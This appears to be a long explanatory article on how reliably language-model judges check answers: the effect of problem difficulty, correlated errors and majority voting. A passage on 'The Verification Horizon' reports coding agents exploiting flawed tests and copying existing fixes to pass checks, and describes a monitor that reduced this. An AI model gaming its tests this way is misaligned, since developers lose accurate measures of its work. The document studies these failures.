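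In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that this question may underlie his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than solving. The difference matters for delegation. If solving a problem takes ten years and checking the solution takes one, checking is much easier than solving, but a reviewer with only an afternoon still can't do it.

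### Models that solve better than they check

These arguments are about what is possible in principle. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) tested language models and found that they were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. The tests covered several benchmarks and model families, with tasks that included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step reasoning.

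This result is odd for questions with one correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability s. It could judge a candidate by solving the question again and comparing answers. It would then accept a correct candidate with probability s. It would reject a wrong candidate with probability at least s, because it would do so whenever it reached the correct answer or a different wrong one. Its accuracy as a judge would be at least s, whatever the mix of correct and wrong candidates for that question. A model that does worse must be judging in some other way, or seeing the candidate must make it less likely to solve the question correctly. Its low score then reflects a bad method of checking and doesn't show that the questions are harder to check than to solve. The argument doesn't apply to writing programs, where two correct solutions can look completely different.

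The paper offers two explanations for the gap. The models were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, which the paper calls "epistemic bias". They also failed to detect small, local errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. In the counting problem about multiples of 3 or 5, such an error might be 33 + 19 − 5 = 47, where the method and arithmetic are right but the overlap should be 6, not 5. Candidates like this are just on the wrong side of the boundary between right and wrong, where checking should be difficult according to the logical argument.

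Most of the judges described earlier also leaned towards acceptance on Hard2Verify, but GPT-5.4 leaned towards rejection on the olympiad proofs in FaithSieve. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found that judges became more accurate when they received a rubric with explicit criteria for correctness. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how people set up the judging task.

Chandak and colleagues found a smaller difference. They tested Qwen models of various sizes on MMLU-Pro, which has exam-style questions from many subjects, and on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. They measured solving by hiding the answer options, and checking by showing the model each option separately and asking whether it was correct. The two accuracies were close, though smaller models were worse at checking.

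Their scoring makes checking look harder than it would if each verdict were scored separately. A model got credit for a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one, and MMLU-Pro questions can have ten options. If a model gives the right verdict on each option 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time. The largest models in the test could solve roughly the same share of questions, so a model could look no better at checking than at solving even if 95% of its individual verdicts were right.

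### When nobody has fully stated the task

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request for software often doesn't determine a correct answer. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba argues that for coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software over many steps), checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Users leave out much of what they want, and often can't say what is missing until they see a program that gets it wrong. Every test suite, rubric or AI judge therefore measures a proxy for what the user intends. Training can widen the gap between the proxy and the user's intention, because a model rewarded for satisfying the proxy also learns to exploit differences between the two.

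The team's own training tasks show how this happens. They come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to real software projects. Each one supplies a fix and some tests. An automated system keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This confirms that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they match the written instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked functions unrelated to the request, or required the output to include a typo from the original code. A program that spelled the word correctly would fail, which is a false negative.

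To filter out bad tasks, the team built an AI judge that could explore the code and run commands, and compared its verdicts with human labels. They rated the judge by its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant cases found and has a maximum of 100. Different versions of the judge scored 91 to 95 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover.

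Defective tasks also distort measures of problem difficulty. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be defective than tasks it solved often. A low pass rate can therefore mean that the problem is hard, that the instructions are unclear or that the tests reject correct solutions.

Some agents found an existing solution instead of working one out. One model did this in 4.3% of its attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team counts these passes as a kind of false positive. But a copied fix may be correct, so the test result can be accurate and still reward behaviour that the developers don't want. After the team added the quality filter and a monitor that watched how agents worked, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts on three versions of a coding benchmark fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately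 rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

*The Verification Horizon* makes a good case that tests are imperfect proxies, but its case that checking is harder than solving is weaker. It compares producing a complex candidate with checking it reliably, but solving requires the candidate to be correct. If the request doesn't say what the user wants, both the generator and the verifier have to guess. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect judge for all programs but doesn't show that an ordinary bug fix is hard to check.

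Unstated intentions make it hard to build a check in advance. In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, one of its authors says that each time a model exploits the proxy, it reveals part of the user's intention that nobody had managed to put into words. The author concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks as models improve.

### What divides the two views

Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different candidates. Wei is thinking of a website that a user can try out, while Wentworth's argument covers any program that anyone could submit. The candidates that real judges see fall somewhere in between and depend partly on the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that the benefit from checking shrinks as the solver and the judge become more similar, and that judges from a different model family help more than a model checking its own work.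 A judge's performance on one generator's mistakes may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on another's.

The two sides also allow the judge different amounts of effort. A judge with as much time and skill as the solver can solve a single-answer question again, so checking it can't be much harder than solving it. People who say checking is easy usually mean something quicker, such as reading a proof once or trying a program on a few inputs. A quick check can miss an error that a longer one would find, and even experts can miss one for years, as they did with Kempe's proof.

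Giving a judge the correct answer can improve its grading more than using a better judge does. Chandak and colleagues had models grade answers to MATH problems and measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer. A reference answer doesn't always help, though. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a loop, there are infinitely many correct graphs, and looking for a loop is easier than checking whether the candidate is isomorphic to a reference graph.

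Unlike a reference answer, a certificate can come from the solver. One commenter on Wentworth's post proposes that anyone who submits a program should also submit a proof that it halts, and that the judge should send back any proof that is too hard to check. This makes the judge's work easy, but it may add to the solver's. Someone who multiplied 83 by 97 already has the factors and can send them with no extra work, but someone who submitted the doubling program with the Collatz loop would have to prove the Collatz conjecture or delete the loop.

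## Which judging errors depend on how hard the problem is

To see how judging errors change as problems get harder, Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and judges. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and 901 problems that test reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which the judges didn't see.

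The researchers ranked the problems by average pass rate and divided them into four equal groups, from hardest to easiest. For each problem, every judge read eight solutions from each generator, half of them correct where possible. The judge explained its assessment of each solution and gave one verdict on it.

### Judges miss more correct answers on hard problems

Judges rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder. This increase in false negatives was consistent across model families and all three subject areas, and the false-negative rate also varied more from one problem to the next when problems were hard. The false-positive rate showed no steady trend with difficulty, and its fluctuations differed from judge to judge.

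Both results survived a change in how the researchers measured difficulty. A pass rate requires an answer key, so they also tried a measure that doesn't. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, answer each problem eight times and treated a problem as harder the more its answers varied:

difficulty = −(sum of pⱼ × log pⱼ) / log 8

Here pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j. The score is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1 if all eight differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. The drop in the true-positive rate also appeared with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two differently worded prompts, though the researchers ran those checks only on mathematics.

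### The judge's own wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues attribute the false negatives to the judges' tendency to compare candidate answers with their own. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, and two of them have the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, counted only one specific ball as a valid return, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

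To measure how common this is, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts for signs that GPT-4o had produced its own solution, and then for mistakes in that solution. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder, and on hard problems they appeared in 39.1% of the false negatives.

That makes faulty solving a large cause of false negatives, but about 61% of them had no detected mistake of this kind. The figure also covers only one judge and depends on GPT-4.1-mini's reading of the explanations. The researchers counted mistakes only in explanations that ended in a wrong rejection, not in those where GPT-4o accepted a correct answer, so it's hard to say how many of the mistakes caused the rejection.

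The two extra prompts also leave the explanation uncertain. One told the judge to solve the problem first, and the other told it to check the solution step by step. Under both, the judge had more trouble recognising correct answers on hard problems. If this happened only because the judge solves the problem itself and compares answers, the step-by-step prompt might have weakened the trend, but a judge can still work out its own answer without being told to.

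Some problems also count as "hard" because models miss a convention of the test. In one item, the solver is told that platypuses are mammals and must decide whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key gives "Uncertain", because none of the given statements rules out an animal being both. The models' average pass rate was only 12%. A Qwen judge rejected "Uncertain" in favor of "No", as many people would. This counts as a false negative on a very hard problem, although the judge's mistake was about the test's convention.

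### A simple model of comparing answers

The following calculation, which doesn't come from any of the studies, illustrates what to expect from a judge that only compares a candidate's answer with its own. Suppose the judge solves a problem correctly with probability s, so it also accepts a correct candidate with probability s. If the judge and the generator are both wrong, their answers match with probability c.

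A wrong candidate passes only if the judge fails to solve the problem, which has probability 1 − s, and also arrives at the same wrong answer. Therefore

false-negative rate = 1 − s

false-positive rate = (1 − s) × c

| Chance that the judge solves the problem (s) | False-negative rate | False-positive rate if c = 0.2 | False-positive rate if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 8% | 24% |
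| 0.3 | 70% | 14% | 42% |

Both rates rise as problems get harder, but the false-positive rate rises only c times as fast. With c = 0.2, moving from easy to hard problems adds 60 percentage points to the false-negative rate and 12 to the false-positive rate. In real data, other differences between problems could easily hide a 12-point rise. With c = 0.6, the false-positive rate rises by 36 points, which would be much easier to detect.

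The value of c therefore matters a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On questions that mostly had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choice among the wrong options. On four-option questions, the average for 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Open-ended problems allow many more wrong answers, which should lower c. But a natural slip, such as forgetting the overlap when counting multiples of 3 or 5, can still lead many models to the same wrong answer.

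Kim and colleagues also tested a judge of this kind by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, with more false positives than false negatives, because it often shared their wrong answers. It underrated more accurate models, with more false negatives than false positives, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

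Models also tend to believe the same false statements when there is no list of options to choose from. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge ready-made claims as true or false. They write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. For the models' written verdicts, ρ averaged 0.25. If each model accepts 30% of false claims, independent errors would make both accept 9% of them, but a correlation of 0.25 raises this to about 14%. A false claim that has fooled one model then has nearly a 50% chance of fooling the other, instead of 30%. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be even more correlated when one model judges another's own output.

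The comparison model also explains why the judges' balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning. Many of these questions have three options. A judge that always picks a wrong option never accepts a correct candidate. If its wrong choices are random, it matches the answers of half of the wrong candidates and rejects only the other half, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With m options and random wrong choices, c is 1/(m − 1), and balanced accuracy falls below 50% exactly when s is below 1/m, which means the judge solves the problems less often than a random guesser would. With ten options, even a judge that never solves a problem would score 44%, which may be why the effect didn't show up on the academic questions.

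### How much the judge's own skill matters

In the same model, balanced accuracy is

(1 + s − (1 − s) × c) / 2

so it should rise in a straight line as the judge gets better at solving. Averaged over all problems, the 15 judges came close to this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, it held clearly only for medium ones.

On mathematics problems with an average pass rate between 20% and 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. With c = 0.2, the model predicts balanced accuracies of 76% and 64%, but both judges scored about 70%. On other hard mathematics problems, judges' scores levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two subject areas better solvers were hardly better judges. The researchers suggest that a judge's verdicts become reliable only once it reaches a high level of solving skill. They may be right, but this doesn't explain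 why a judge that solved 60% of the problems was no more accurate than one that solved 40%.

The pattern also fails on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the mathematics problems with pass rates above 90%, yet their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. A comparing judge built from either model should be almost perfect on these problems, so the difference must come from something other than solving ability, such as skill at finding flaws.

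Problem difficulty affects whether a stronger judge is worth paying for. The researchers compared how much the pass rate rose when GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered solutions. GPT-4o's advantage was smallest on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems and on solutions from strong generators. In those cases, neither judge raised the pass rate by more than about 10 percentage points, so the smaller model wasn't good value either.

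### Who wrote the wrong answer

False positives depended much more on which model wrote the answer than on how hard the problem was. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a far stronger solver. Nearly all the judges accepted wrong answers from stronger generators more often, in all three subject areas. Difficulty can't explain this, because the comparison used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer, and took one wrong answer per problem from each. Correct answers from strong generators were also slightly easier to recognise. Unit tests, too, accept more wrong programs from stronger models.

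One problem in the paper shows how this can happen. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 consist of two odd primes and one consists of two 2s, so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that an odd prime plus 2 gives an odd sum, but then counted those pairs as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge, detected the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o left out the pair of 2s and answered 25/36, but its reasoning after that mistake was consistent. Qwen2.5-72B repeated that reasoning step by step and accepted it, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama-3.1-8B's solution.

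Zhou and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. They had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers contained these visible faults.

The comparison model can explain part of the effect. If more accurate models share more wrong answers, c should be higher when both the judge and the generator are strong. But c can't exceed 1, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 − s. Under this model, a rate of 83% would require the judge to solve at most 17% of the problems. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% even on problems that most models got wrong, so a substantial share of its false positives probably came from following the candidate's argument instead of comparing answers.

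*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) provides direct evidence that a written argument can sway a judge. In its experiments, Qwen3 models judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers with or without seeing the reasoning that led to them. In one set, about 36% of the answers were correct. The error rates below are calculated from the shares of wrong verdicts that the paper reports.

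| Judge | False-positive rate, answer only | False-positive rate, with reasoning | False-negative rate, answer only | False-negative rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 92% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 90% | 4% | 1% |

The questions were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty didn't change. Seeing the reasoning made the two smaller judges accept almost every answer. The largest judge already accepted nearly all the answers without seeing the reasoning.

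*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that, across 12 models, judges accepted more of a generator's wrong answers the more its solutions resembled their own. The paper links these false positives to the smaller benefit of verification when the judge and generator are similar. A strong generator's solutions may look more like what a strong judge would have written than a weak generator's do.

Errors in the answer keys might also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer is marked wrong, and a judge's acceptance of it counts as a false positive. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, the exam-style benchmark, that all 37 tested models failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But most of the 160 questions had a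 correct key, and the keys would have to be wrong on about half of the problems to explain the whole gap between 32% and 83%.

Strong generators therefore gained less from a judge than weak to medium generators, whose mistakes the judge could still catch. On 181 mathematics problems with pass rates between 70% and 80%, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Solving the same problems alone, GPT-4o scored 95.2% and used an average of 482 tokens per problem. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge, and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per solution it judged.

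### The mix of generators can distort the trend

The flat true-negative rate needs a closer look because generators matter so much and their mix differed between difficulty groups. Zhou and colleagues pooled the wrong answers of all 15 models within each group. Strong models make few mistakes on easy problems, so most of the wrong answers there come from weak models. On the hardest problems, every model gives many wrong answers.

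Suppose a weak model gets an easy problem wrong in 20 of 64 attempts and a strong model gets it wrong once. Under the sampling rule, the judge gets four wrong answers from the weak model and one from the strong model. For a hard problem that both models always get wrong, it gets eight from each. If the judge accepts 30% of the weak model's wrong answers and 80% of the strong model's, regardless of difficulty, its false-positive rate is (4 × 30% + 1 × 80%) / 5 = 40% on the easy problem and 55% on the hard one.

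The changing mix should therefore have increased false positives on hard problems, but the pooled results show no steady rise. The effect may have been small compared with everything else that differed between problems. Judges may also have become slightly stricter about each generator's wrong answers as the problems got harder, which would have cancelled out the effect.

The mix of generators can't have caused the true-positive rate to fall on harder problems. Strong models produce a larger share of the correct answers on those problems, and judges accept their correct answers slightly more readily, which would raise the true-positive rate there compared with an even mix. The researchers also examined three generators separately, each with two judges, and found the same decline in all six combinations.

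### Evidence that false positives do change with difficulty

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed existing data in which one generator, Llama-3.1-70B, had produced all the candidate answers, so a changing mix of generators can't affect the result. The model had answered each of 646 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark 100 times, and eight language models had judged the answers. Iyengar calculated the judges' true-positive and false-positive rates for each question and compared them with the question's difficulty. The rank correlations were 0.54 for the true-positive rate and 0.65 for the false-positive rate, where 0 means no consistent relation and 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

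Iyengar doesn't state whether a higher difficulty value means a harder or an easier question, but the rest of the paper suggests it means an easier one. The paper models difficulty through the probability that the generator solves a task, which is higher for easy tasks. It also describes "the same coupling" in a judge of software fixes that is more lenient on easy tasks. The opposite reading would mean that judges recognise correct answers better on harder questions, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' findings. So the correlations most likely mean that judges accept more correct and incorrect answers on easy questions than on hard ones.

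If so, false positives become less common as questions get harder, the reverse of what the comparison model predicts. But the judges may be no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct and 60% of wrong answers to easy questions, and 70% of correct and 35% of wrong answers to hard ones. Its balanced accuracy is 67.5% on both. It just accepts fewer answers to hard questions, both correct and wrong, as it might if it rejected any answer it couldn't follow.

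The software data came from an AI agent that had written 22 fixes for each of 492 reported problems in real programs. A language model then estimated the probability that each fix was correct. The average estimate for a problem correlated at 0.59 with the agent's success rate on it. Some correlation is expected, because easier problems have more correct fixes. Iyengar also fitted a version of his forecasting method in which the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong fixes could vary from problem to problem. This cut the method's forecasting error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points, so the judge's error rates seem to differ between problems.

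Zhou and colleagues repeated their main tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. These judges also recognised fewer correct answers on hard problems, but this time the true-negative rate fell too, in all three subject areas, so the false-positive rate rose with difficulty, as the comparison model predicts. Longer reasoning may give the judge more chance to finish its own solution, so that its verdicts depend more on whether it can solve the problem. The experiment wasn't designed to test that idea, and it covered only two models from the same family.

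Other studies find that judging gets worse on harder problems but don't show which type of error is responsible. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that across nine kinds of task, models judged more accurately on tasks they solved more often. Plain accuracy exaggerates this link, because even a judge that accepts everything scores higher on tasks the generator solves more often. Judges did better than the solving rates would suggest on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and worse on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

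*Checking the Checkers* reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranked models using only judgements from CompassVerifier, a specialised checker, and compared the result with a gold-standard ranking. Agreement, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.81 on one mathematics competition and 0.75 and 0.73 on two harder ones. Either paper's result could come from more false negatives, more false positives, or both.

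### Do the results hold for newer judges?

Most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests date from 2024 and 2025, and all except the two thinking models wrote fairly short explanations. Many newer judges reason at length, so the results for the thinking models may be a better guide to how newer judges behave. The problems have also become easier for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports strong results on difficult proof competitions, so a problem that was in the hardest group in 2025 may now be of medium difficulty.

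Newer judges can make very few errors of one kind. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 3.1 accepted no wrong proofs. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct ones. The older DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, each time because of an error that wasn't there. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared automated grades for solutions to the 2026 US olympiad with the grades after human review, and concluded that automated grading was accurate. But the automated grades may have influenced the reviewers, which would make the two sets of grades closer than if the reviewers had graded independently.

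However, model checkers can still be too lenient. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a model to check whether solutions were complete, then examined the 17 cases where it disagreed with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was right in 13 of them. In ten of those, the checker had accepted a solution that left out an important step, and in three it had been too strict. Many of the ten solutions had the right overall approach, which makes a missing step easy to overlook. The comparison couldn't reveal errors that both models made.

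These tests measure how often newer judges err on particular collections of problems, but not how their errors change with difficulty. A judge with a false-positive rate near zero on today's test problems could still accept many wrong solutions to problems it can't solve.

### How far "unrelated" is justified

False negatives clearly depend on difficulty. They became more common on hard problems for the ordinary judges, the thinking judges and probably the judges in the GPQA data. The groups used different models and problems, and the changing mix of generators would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

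Difficulty alone doesn't predict whether a judge will accept more wrong answers, though calling the two unrelated is too strong. False positives show no steady trend on average, but that average combines judges whose trends differed and a mix of generators that changed with difficulty. Where Iyengar held the generator fixed, false positives probably fell on harder questions, while for the two thinking judges they rose. The generator predicts false positives much better than difficulty does. People tend to use their strongest generators on their hardest problems, so a judge can face more convincing mistakes there even if difficulty itself has no effect on its false-positive rate.

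## How error rates change in theory when a judge votes many times

A language-model judge can change its verdict from one call to the next, so developers often ask it several times and accept a candidate only if more than half of the verdicts are in favor. The mathematical case for this dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet argued that a large jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict by majority vote if each member is right more often than wrong.

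### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability e of being wrong, and that e is below one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number of votes k, the majority is wrong if more than k/2 votes are wrong:

probability of a wrong majority = sum over all j > k/2 of C(k, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(k − j)

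Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of k. For wrong candidates, e is the false-positive rate, the probability that a single call accepts the candidate. If that rate is 30%, exactly two of three calls accept with probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9%, and all three accept with probability 2.7%. A majority vote of three therefore lowers the false-positive rate to 21.6%. Five votes lower it to 16.3%, nine to 9.9% and 25 to just under 2%.

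If each vote has a probability e of being wrong, and e is below 0.5, more votes help because they correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. Adding two votes to an odd number can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go against it. The probabilities that a one-vote majority is wrong or right are in the ratio e to 1 − e. Two correct votes overturn a wrong majority with probability (1 − e)², and two wrong votes overturn a right one with probability e². Corrections and new errors therefore occur in the ratio e(1 − e)² to (1 − e)e², which simplifies to 1 − e to e. With e = 0.3, there are seven corrections for every three new errors.

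When e is above one half, the same ratio makes voting increase the error rate. If a judge accepts 60% of wrong candidates, a vote of three accepts 64.8% of them and a vote of nine accepts 73.3%. For voting to reduce both kinds of error, e must be below one half for wrong candidates and for correct candidates separately. Suppose this judge has a false-negative rate of 5%. Its balanced accuracy is 67.5%, above the 50% expected from chance. A vote of nine almost eliminates false negatives but raises the false-positive rate to 73.3%, so balanced accuracy falls to 63.3%.

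When e is below one half, the error shrinks exponentially. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use the standard bound

probability of a wrong majority ≤ (4e(1 − e))^(k/2)

The bound has a short proof. Each pattern of votes with a wrong majority has probability at most (e(1 − e))^(k/2), and k votes can form only 2^k patterns, so multiplying the two gives the bound. For e = 0.3 and nine votes, the bound is 46%, well above the true error rate of 9.9%, but each further vote multiplies the bound by about 0.92. With 159 votes, the error rate must be below one in a million. If votes were independent, a developer could make a mediocre judge almost perfect by paying for more calls.

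### Independence holds only for one candidate at a time

The errors of repeated calls to a judge aren't necessarily independent, even though the calls normally run separately and without access to one another's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Repeated calls share even more than human jurors do, since the same model reads the same candidate with the same instructions.

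A rival model gives each candidate its own acceptance propensity q, the probability that one fresh call accepts it. The votes are independent only once the candidate is fixed. Iyengar uses this model to plan how many judge calls to buy. It describes repeated calls to a single judge model almost literally. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if each response is an independent draw under the same prompt and settings, the verdicts on one item are exactly like tosses of the same biased coin. The description fails if the prompt, the judge model's version or the way the server runs it changes between calls.

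Condorcet assumed that votes are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. When one judge votes many times, which of these holds usually depends on whether the candidates are taken together or one at a time. Averaged over all wrong candidates, a judge with a 30% false-positive rate is right more often than wrong, but its votes are correlated, because one acceptance makes it more likely that the candidate is one the judge tends to get wrong. For a single candidate the votes are independent, but on some candidates the judge is wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

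### The error floor

For a candidate with propensity q, the probability that a majority of k calls accepts is

B(k, q) = sum over all j > k/2 of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j)

As k grows, the share of calls that accept gets closer and closer to q. If q is above one half, B(k, q) therefore approaches 1, and if q is below one half, it approaches 0. If q is exactly one half, an odd number of votes accepts half the time however large k is. The false-positive rate of the vote is the average of B(k, q) over wrong candidates, so with unlimited votes

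false-positive rate → share of wrong candidates with q above 1/2

false-negative rate → share of correct candidates with q below 1/2

with candidates at exactly one half counting as half a candidate each. These limits are the error floors, the error rates that remain when the number of votes is unlimited. With fewer votes, the error rate can be above or below the floor.

The judge in the earlier example would still have a 30% false-positive rate on a single call if q were 0.1 for 75% of wrong candidates and 0.9 for the other 25%, because 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. With repeated voting, the judge would soon reject nearly every candidate in the larger group but accept nearly every one in the smaller group.

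| Votes | False-positive rate if q = 0.3 for every wrong candidate | False-positive rate if q = 0.1 for 75% and 0.9 for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 25.4% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 25% |

Nine votes reduce the error rate of the judge in the last column by five percentage points, which is almost the largest reduction that voting can achieve.

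Voting can also make a judge with a 30% single-call error rate worse. If half of the wrong candidates have q = 0.6 and the judge never accepts the other half, the error rate is 30% with one call, 32.4% with three votes and 36.7% with nine, and the floor is 50%. A single-call rate of 30% is compatible with any floor from 0% to just under 60%. The floor can't reach 60% because candidates with q above one half contribute more than half of their share to the single-call rate.

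According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, adding votes never hurts if, for every distance from one half, the voters' chance of being right is that far above one half at least as often as it is that far below. The judge in the table meets this condition, since it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of wrong candidates and 10% of the time on one quarter. The judge with q = 0.6 fails it, because it is right 40% of the time on half of the wrong candidates and there are none on which it is right 60% of the time.

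The error rate approaches the floor as votes are added, but candidates with q near one half can need a very large number of votes. Majority voting eventually rejects a wrong candidate with q = 0.49, but it takes nearly 7,000 votes to bring the chance of acceptance down to 5%. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with 14 votes, where a coin toss breaks ties. If a model is right with probability 0.7 on every item, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If the probability is 0.51 on half of the items and 0.89 on the rest, the average is still 0.7, but the majority is right only 76.5% of the time.

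Dietrich and List (2004) studied the same structure in juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no evidence. In the simplest version of their model, each juror has the same probability p of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the evidence itself is sometimes misleading. If p = 0.9 and the evidence is misleading in 25% of innocent defendants' cases, the number of guilty votes follows the same formula as for the judge in the table. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

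Proofs differ from court cases because a wrong proof contains an error that an ideal judge would find, whereas misleading evidence can fool even an ideal juror. The floor on the error rate for proofs therefore depends on the judge. More calls to the same judge can't lower it, but a different model or prompt may have a lower floor.

The votes also can't show which candidates are affected. If a wrong candidate and a correct candidate both have q = 0.9, about nine in ten calls will accept each of them, so someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell them apart.

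### What two calls per candidate reveal

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether repeated votes are close to independent. The test requires a set of candidates that someone has already marked wrong, and two fresh calls to the judge on each. If q is 0.3 for all of them, both calls accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. With the two groups from the table, both accept

0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 21%

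of the time. With 200 wrong candidates, the expected number of double acceptances is 18 in one case and 42 in the other, and chance will rarely move either count by more than about 12.

The test works because the probability of a double acceptance is the average of q², which equals the square of the average q plus the variance of q. Any excess over 9% therefore measures how much q differs between wrong candidates. If f is the false-positive rate and A is the share of wrong candidates that both calls accept, the correlation between the errors of two calls is

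r = (A − f²) / (f × (1 − f))

For the two groups, r = (0.21 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.57. The same calculation works for false negatives if it uses correct candidates and double rejections.

The two-call test shows that there is a problem but doesn't measure the floor. If 43% of wrong candidates had q = 0.7 and the judge never accepted the others, the single-call rate would still be 30% and the double-acceptance rate 21%, but the floor would be 43% instead of 25%. Simple limits do follow from the two rates:

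2A − f ≤ floor ≤ 3f − 2A

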